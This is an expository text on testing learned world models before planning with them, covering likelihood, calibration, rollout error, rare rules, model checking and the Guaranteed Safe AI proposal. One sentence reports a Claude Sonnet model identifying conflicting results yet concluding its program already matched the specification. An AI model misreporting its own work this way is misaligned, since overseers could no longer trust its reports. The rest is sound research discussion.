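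The choice of approximate inference method can matter as much as how the planning problem is formulated. Wu and Khardon compared planners that condition on reward and read off the actions with planners that score a plan by its probability of reward and then improve it. With belief propagation, scoring plans worked better. With mean-field inference, which treats all the variables as independent, the two approaches did not differ significantly, and both did poorly in some domains. In two domains, mean-field inference produced better actions when Wu and Khardon kept its estimates of future states fixed.

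Policy search is a good choice when an agent will face the same kind of problem many times and a person can write most of the policy. In the sailing example, the search had to find one number, and in the traveller example it had to find one preference per road. Like any trained policy, the result can be reused without the repeated planning that Monte Carlo tree search and model predictive control require.

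For a single decision with rare large rewards, forward search is safer because it averages directly over chance outcomes. It also handles hidden state more naturally when it searches over beliefs, since the value of an observation follows from the actions it makes possible. Conditioning also has no special advantage when success is rare. If one run in a million succeeds, an engine that draws from the prior and discards failures needs about a million runs to find a success.

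For the learned programs in earlier sections, these considerations mostly favour search. Message passing requires an explicit description of which variables affect which, and thousands of lines of generated Python don't provide one in a usable form. Black-box policy search only has to run the code, so it would be easier to use with such a model, but the resulting policy could learn to exploit the model's errors, as any policy trained in simulation can.

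## Testing and verifying a learned model before acting on it

A plan found inside a learned model is only as reliable as the model is in the situations the plan leads to. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, first comparing the model's predictions with held-out data, then comparing its simulated episodes with real ones, and then checking long rollouts, rare rules, and finally the decisions the model leads to. A model can pass any of the earlier tests and still fail a later one.

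### Held-out predictions

Held-out data are recordings that were not used to write or fit the program. They should be whole episodes, because neighbouring steps in an episode share hidden facts, such as which doors are locked. The recordings are no longer held out once someone uses the program's failures on them to repair it.

The basic score is the average log-likelihood per prediction. In the earlier door example, 30% of doors are locked and an unlocked door opens on 90% of pushes. A program that gives every first push a 63% chance of success scores

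0.63 ln 0.63 + 0.37 ln 0.37 ≈ −0.66.

A program fitted to the operator's misleading logs predicts 90% and scores −0.92. Over 100 doors, the record is about 2 × 10¹¹ times less probable under this program. Unlike coverage, likelihood also penalises predictions that are too broad.

A model is calibrated if events it predicts with 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. To check this, one groups the predictions by probability and compares each group's probability with how often the events happened. The program that predicts 90% fails this check, because only 63% of those pushes succeed. But calibration doesn't measure how informative a model is. If the robot could see the locks, a program could predict 90% for unlocked doors and 0% for locked ones. It would score −0.23, much better than the program that predicts 63% for every door, although both are perfectly calibrated.

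### Simulated episodes and long rollouts

The next test generates whole episodes from the model and compares them with real ones. This exposes a program that, as in the earlier example, wrongly resamples whether the door is locked at each push, even though it predicts the right success rate for first pushes. After five pushes at each of 100 doors, about 30 real doors are still shut, while a simulation rarely leaves more than two shut.

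The best quantities to compare are those the plan depends on, such as the longest run of failures or how often two observables are high at the same time. CASSANDRA's coffee-shop models had nearly equal one-step errors but led to budgets that differed by a factor of ten.

Small errors also build up over a rollout. If each step is correct with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, a 30-step rollout is entirely correct with probability

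0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%.

If errors are independent across steps, a model with 95% accuracy per step gets only about 21% of 30-step rollouts entirely right. Getting 90% of them right would take about 99.65% accuracy per step.

Real errors are rarely independent. A model can be 99% accurate per step and still get 99% of rollouts right if all its mistakes fall in one episode out of 100. But an early mistake can also take the simulation into states where the model is untested, and its accuracy may then fall further. It is therefore better to measure accuracy over long rollouts directly than to estimate it from per-step accuracy. The test should start from a real state and let the model build on its own predictions, because resetting it to the true state after each step would hide how errors accumulate.

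In a random environment, even a perfect model won't reproduce a particular episode. One can run the model many times and check that the real outcome falls inside the model's central 90% range about 90% of the time, at 5, 10 and 30 steps ahead. If the agent's actions responded to what it saw, the test should run the same policy in the model as in the real environment. If it replayed the recorded actions, the simulated agent would, for example, dodge zombies where they were in the recording, not where they are in the simulation.

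### Rules that random testing misses

If a rule matters in a fraction r of episodes, N independent test episodes all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, from July 2026, measures how much harm missing such a rule can do. The study uses a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, with one added rule. If both generals survive to the 100-move limit, the player with more pieces wins, instead of the game ending in a draw as it originally would.

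The rule decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between players that used tree search. Half may be too high, because in another of the paper's measurements, with a limited search budget, the search players reached the move limit in only 27.5% of games. The usual acceptance check compares a generated program with the true game on random play, here about 40 games. The chance that the rule decides none of these games is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36%.

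| Model used for planning | Win rate against a player with the true rules | Loss relative to a fair match |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | 49.5% | none |
| Hand-written, lacks only the added rule | 40.4% | 9.1 points |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini from incomplete rules, passed the check | 34.5% | 15.4 points |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini from complete rules | 47.1% | 2.4 points |

Draws count as half a win. The second row is the clearest evidence because the two players differed in only one rule. The faulty model agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the states that its planner visited. Its loss of 9.1 points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 11.7. In the third row, nine of 20 generated programs passed the check, and in all nine cases the rule had never affected the sample.

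A second game, Beacon, gives each player a hidden type that the opponent can infer from the player's moves. A deliberately faulty inference function was wrong only in the final round, which random players reach in one in 65,536 games. The function passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random test games, but an agent using it then lost all 1,200 games it played. Replacing one of the random test games with a game by a competent planner exposed the error.

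Both games are artificial, and the study found no such gap in several ordinary small games whose rules it gave in full. The two artificial games still show that the test data should include competent play. If a rule decides half of competent games, a sample of seven has a 99% chance of including at least one game that the rule decides. With random play, the sample would need 180 games to have the same chance.

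Detecting the missing rule did not lead to a repair. GPT-5.4 models failed to add it even when given 54 real examples, although they coded it correctly at once when the written rules included it. In a spot check, a Claude Sonnet model identified the conflicting results but concluded that its program already matched the specification. The models may have given the incomplete description more weight than the data. A general inability of language models to infer rules from examples is an unlikely explanation, because Schema succeeded in games with no written rules.

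Some rules seldom come into play even when an agent plays competently, so testing them requires setting up the situation deliberately, as Khan and colleagues did with their paired scenarios. A natural approach is to test each law in one state that just satisfies its precondition and another that just fails it. This is easy in a simulator with editable state, but a robot may have to create the situation physically.

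### Accurate predictions and good decisions

*Mind-Studio*, from June 2026, tests the link between prediction and decisions in four Atari games. At each decision, the researchers took a snapshot of the real game and tried each possible action for eight frames (16 in Skiing) in both the learned program and the real emulator. A prediction counted as correct only if the player's character finished on the same pixel in both. A language model then chose an action based on the predicted results.

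The researchers kept this planner fixed and changed the source of the predictions. The table shows results with Qwen3-Coder as the planner. Accuracy refers to the actions the planner chose. The outcome is subgoals reached in Montezuma's Revenge and the game's own count of achievements in the other games.

| Game | PoE-World accuracy | Mind-Studio accuracy | PoE-World outcome | Mind-Studio outcome | Outcome with real previews |
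|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0% | 49% | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Assault | 68% | 95% | 42 | 84 | 21 |
| Alien | 48% | 50% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Skiing | 17% | 9% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, much better predictions did not change the outcome. In Assault, perfect previews from the real emulator led to a lower score than previews from either learned program, though each result comes from a single run. PoE-World's own planner was too slow for this comparison, so the table doesn't show how well the full PoE-World system plays.

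The paper provides weak evidence that more accurate eight-frame previews improve play. Across five planners, it compares 56 pairs of prediction sources that differed in accuracy. The more accurate source did at least as well in 44 pairs, which the paper treats as support for using accuracy as a proxy for performance, but 28 of those were ties. In the other 28 pairs, the more accurate source won 16 times and lost 12. If accuracy made no difference and each source were equally likely to win, a result at least that favorable would occur about 29% of the time.

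One explanation is that a short preview doesn't show the harm an action does later. In Skiing, holding "left" for 16 frames turns the skier so far that downward speed falls almost to zero. Good play also requires search. On one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, Zeng and colleagues found that a program passed all 252 checks against the record, but an agent without planning tools still took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

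### How planning finds the model's errors

Search tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each have a true value of 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, it will be about 8.2. Comparing more plans therefore increases the expected overestimate for the chosen plan, even though the model's errors average zero across all plans.

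Ordinary held-out data can't reveal this effect, because the actions in it were not chosen by optimising against this model. The last test before deployment should therefore run some of the planner's plans in the real environment, if that is safe, and compare the predicted rewards with the actual ones. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* also proves a bound for scores that run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Planning with a faulty model instead of the true one changes the expected score by at most the probability that the planner's search ever consults the model where it is wrong.

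Testing can continue while the agent acts. Schema stops a plan at the first wrong prediction. When Zeng and colleagues removed this check, 58% of the agent's actions in ten games came after a wrong prediction in the same plan. In one case, the agent assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy.

In a random environment, a wrong guess about one event is not necessarily a sign of error. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, describe a rule that allows for this. It raises an alarm when

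−log p(observation) > κ × H,

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, or its average surprise, and κ is a tuned constant. If a zombie has three equally likely moves, every move has a surprise of 1.1, equal to the entropy, so there is no alarm when κ = 2. If a model gives the player a 0.1% chance of passing through a wall and the player does so, the surprise is 6.9 against an entropy of 0.008, and the alarm goes off. It would also go off if the model were correct and the rare event simply happened, so a single alarm is a reason to stop and investigate, not proof of an error.

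### Actions missing from the data

Data from one way of behaving can leave other actions untested. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains why a model trained on such data may stop responding to the action at all. If a policy π chose the recorded actions, the record follows the distribution

P(s′ | s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s),

with the sum over actions. Where π nearly always takes the same action, a model can fit the record well by predicting what usually happens next, whatever action someone asks about.

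A learned model can largely ignore the action it is given. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) gives an example from a grid world with four rooms. A neural model trained on 150 expert runs predicted the expert's usual move almost regardless of the action it received, while a model trained on 300,000 runs responded to the action. A simple test for this problem is to give a model the same state with each possible action and check that the predictions differ where they should.

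In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) define a support-restricted model as one that covers only the actions an agent sometimes takes after a given history. For any other action, the agent's experience defines no prediction, so the model returns a special failure symbol and stays in a failure state.

In one example, a hidden bit produces noisy observations. One action resets the bit at random and the other holds it fixed. An agent that could hold the bit forever would keep collecting evidence about it, so a complete model has to distinguish infinitely many beliefs. But the agent in the example never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it, so a model of this agent's possible experience needs only five ordinary states and the failure state. This model predicts everything the agent will see, but it cannot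 predict what would happen if the agent held the bit a third time before resetting it.

A transition program written in Python will usually return an answer even for actions that were never tested. This happened with Pinductor's programs on Block, where none of the demonstrations pushed the gripper against an edge. A safer program could return "unknown" for such actions, so that the planner can avoid or test them.

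### Testing on new tasks

A model may work well for one task but fail on other questions about the same environment. Warrier and colleagues' protocol, WorldTest, therefore separates learning from testing. An agent first explores an environment without rewards and can reset it at any time. It knows what type of test will follow but not the details. The test then takes place in a changed version of the environment or with a new goal. The protocol scores only the agent's behaviour, so it can compare people, neural networks and programs.

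AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, 17 of them random. Each has three tasks:

- Fill in the hidden part of a final picture by choosing from six options.
- Notice when one of the environment's rules changes.
- Reach a given arrangement of part of the grid.

The researchers tested 517 people and five reasoning models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. They report that people had near-perfect scores and beat every model on all three types of task, while the models often failed. For comparison, an agent acting at random reached the planning goal within 1,000 steps 40% of the time on average. It always succeeded in nine environments and never in 13.

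However, the "human" score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt. On a problem scored as right or wrong, five successes in 20 are enough for a human score of 1. If every person had a 50% chance of solving a problem, the human score would be 1 more than 99% of the time, whereas a model with the same ability would average 0.5. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because some participants made little effort, but this choice makes the gap between people and models look larger than it would if typical attempts were compared.

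The differences in how people and models explored may be more informative. Resets made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions and waiting another 12.5%, while the two together made up less than 7% in every model. After a reset, people also tended to repeat many of their earlier actions, as one would to test a hypothesis. The models often kept the rules they had learned even when they detected contrary evidence in the test.

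When *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, it still compared people with five models that are now more than a year old. Schema's 2026 results suggest that newer models with tools for checking their programs would do much better, but Schema was tested on different games.

### What a reader can check

The claim that people can read, edit and verify these programs clearly holds when a program has only a few laws. A reader of the door program can see that the lock is drawn in the wrong place, that a locked door can never open, or that the program ignores the key. In the chess-like game, inspecting the code settled whether a generated program contained the extra rule. But the inspector knew which rule to look for, and an omission is harder to notice without a list of what the program should contain.

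Reading the code is less reliable when laws interact. Twenty laws form 190 pairs that could interact, and 500 laws form almost 125,000. In a product of experts, a law's code doesn't determine its effect, because its weight may be close to zero or other laws may outweigh it. Editing one law may also require refitting the weights of the rest. The published evaluations of PoE-World and OneLife measured predictions and plans, not whether readers could find errors in the code.

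A careful reader can misread even a short program. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, generated belief functions crashed in three games because the instructions gave a parameter the same name as a function that the code had to call. The author at first blamed the language model, but renaming the parameter removed the crashes.

"Verified" can also mean several things. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a verified program is one that ran, kept its declared invariants and passed some probes. With one weak language model, every program was accepted although none had all its rules right. A much stronger check is possible when the true rules are available and the game is small. For tic-tac-toe, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* compared a generated program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect play.

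### Exact model checking and sampling

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely an event is under a given model. PRISM and Storm, two widely used tools, build the model's reachable states and compute this probability from the model's transition probabilities. If the model leaves the choice of action open, they can compute the event's highest and lowest probability over all policies.

Take the Tiger agent that listens until one side leads by two sounds. In PRISM's language, with `lead` counting the correct sounds minus the wrong ones, the model is:

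```
dtmc
module listening
  lead : [-2..2] init 0;
  [] lead > -2 & lead < 2 ->
       0.85 : (lead' = lead + 1) + 0.15 : (lead' = lead - 1);
endmodule
```

The query `P=? [ F lead = -2 ]` asks for the probability that the agent eventually opens the tiger's door. Writing x₀, x₁ and x₋₁ for this probability at each lead, the tool solves

x₀ = 0.85x₁ + 0.15x₋₁, x₁ = 0.15x₀, x₋₁ = 0.85x₀ + 0.15.

The answer is x₀ ≈ 3.0%. It covers every possible sequence of sounds, including arbitrarily long ones that no list of runs could contain.

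As with enumeration, the disadvantage is that each extra binary variable can double the number of states. Compact representations sometimes help. PRISM and Storm also can't read arbitrary Python, so someone has to translate a learned program into a form they accept and then check the translation.

Sampling only requires running the program. If N independent runs contain no failure, then with confidence 1 − δ the failure rate is at most about ln(1/δ)/N. For 3,000 runs and 95% confidence, this is

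ln(20)/3,000 ≈ 0.1%.

The bound doesn't depend on how many states the model has. But if the Tiger agent waits for a lead of five sounds, its exact failure rate is 0.017%, and about 60% of batches of 3,000 runs contain no failure. From such a batch, we could conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Lowering the bound to 0.017% would take about 17,500 runs without a failure.

Both answers apply only to the model. If the agent's real hearing accuracy is 75% instead of the modeled 85%, the true failure rate with a lead of five is 0.41%, 24 times the exact figure computed from the model.

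If the model is exactly right except in some set of situations, the real failure rate is at most the model's failure rate plus the probability of entering that set. If 3,000 real episodes under the same policy contain no mismatch, that probability is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the total is below about 0.12%. The program must be finalized before these episodes are collected, and any model error the agent encounters must be detectable. This works for a wrong game rule but not for a wrong hearing accuracy, because an incorrect sound is possible whether the accuracy is 75% or 85%. To check a probability, the agent needs to estimate an interval for it from many observations.

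### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose basing safety guarantees for AI systems on this kind of model. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm.

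In the Tiger problem, the PRISM program is the world model, "the chance of opening the tiger's door is below 0.1%" is the specification, and the model checker is the verifier. The proposal's goal is to use the same three parts for powerful AI systems acting in the physical world.

Guarantees of this kind were still a research goal in 2026. ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on them through its Safeguarded AI programme. Baltieri and colleagues' definition of unsupported actions identifies a condition that such a guarantee would have to satisfy. None of PoE-World, OneLife, Pinductor and Schema produces a proof that its learned model matches the environment it learned from.

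The most serious objection is that nobody can write an accurate enough model of the world, particularly of people and other AI systems. The usual reply is that the model can be conservative instead of accurate. For example, a model checker can accept a range for the hearing accuracy, say 75% to 90%, and report the worst-case failure rate, 0.41%. The guarantee then holds for any true value in that range. This works for known quantities with uncertain values, but not for a mechanism the model omits, like the missing rule in the chess-like game. And if the ranges are wide enough to cover every possibility, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action.

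A second reply is to monitor the system and switch to a simpler, safe controller when observations contradict the model's predictions. This is practical when the agent can stop safely and the first error is small, but it is not enough if the first sign of an error is an accident. An AI system that finds new strategies will also tend to take actions for which there are no data, so the model would be least reliable for the actions where the guarantee matters most.

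Critics also doubt that anyone can define "harm" mathematically or prove much about a large neural network. Supporters can start with narrower requirements, such as keeping a drug dose below a limit, and verify each proposed plan or a small controller instead of the network that produced it. AI systems have become far better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2024, which makes the verifier look more feasible, but better proofs don't make the world model more accurate. The proposal is therefore most credible for narrow engineered systems, where people can measure the important quantities, restrict the actions and test the model under the conditions in which it will be used.
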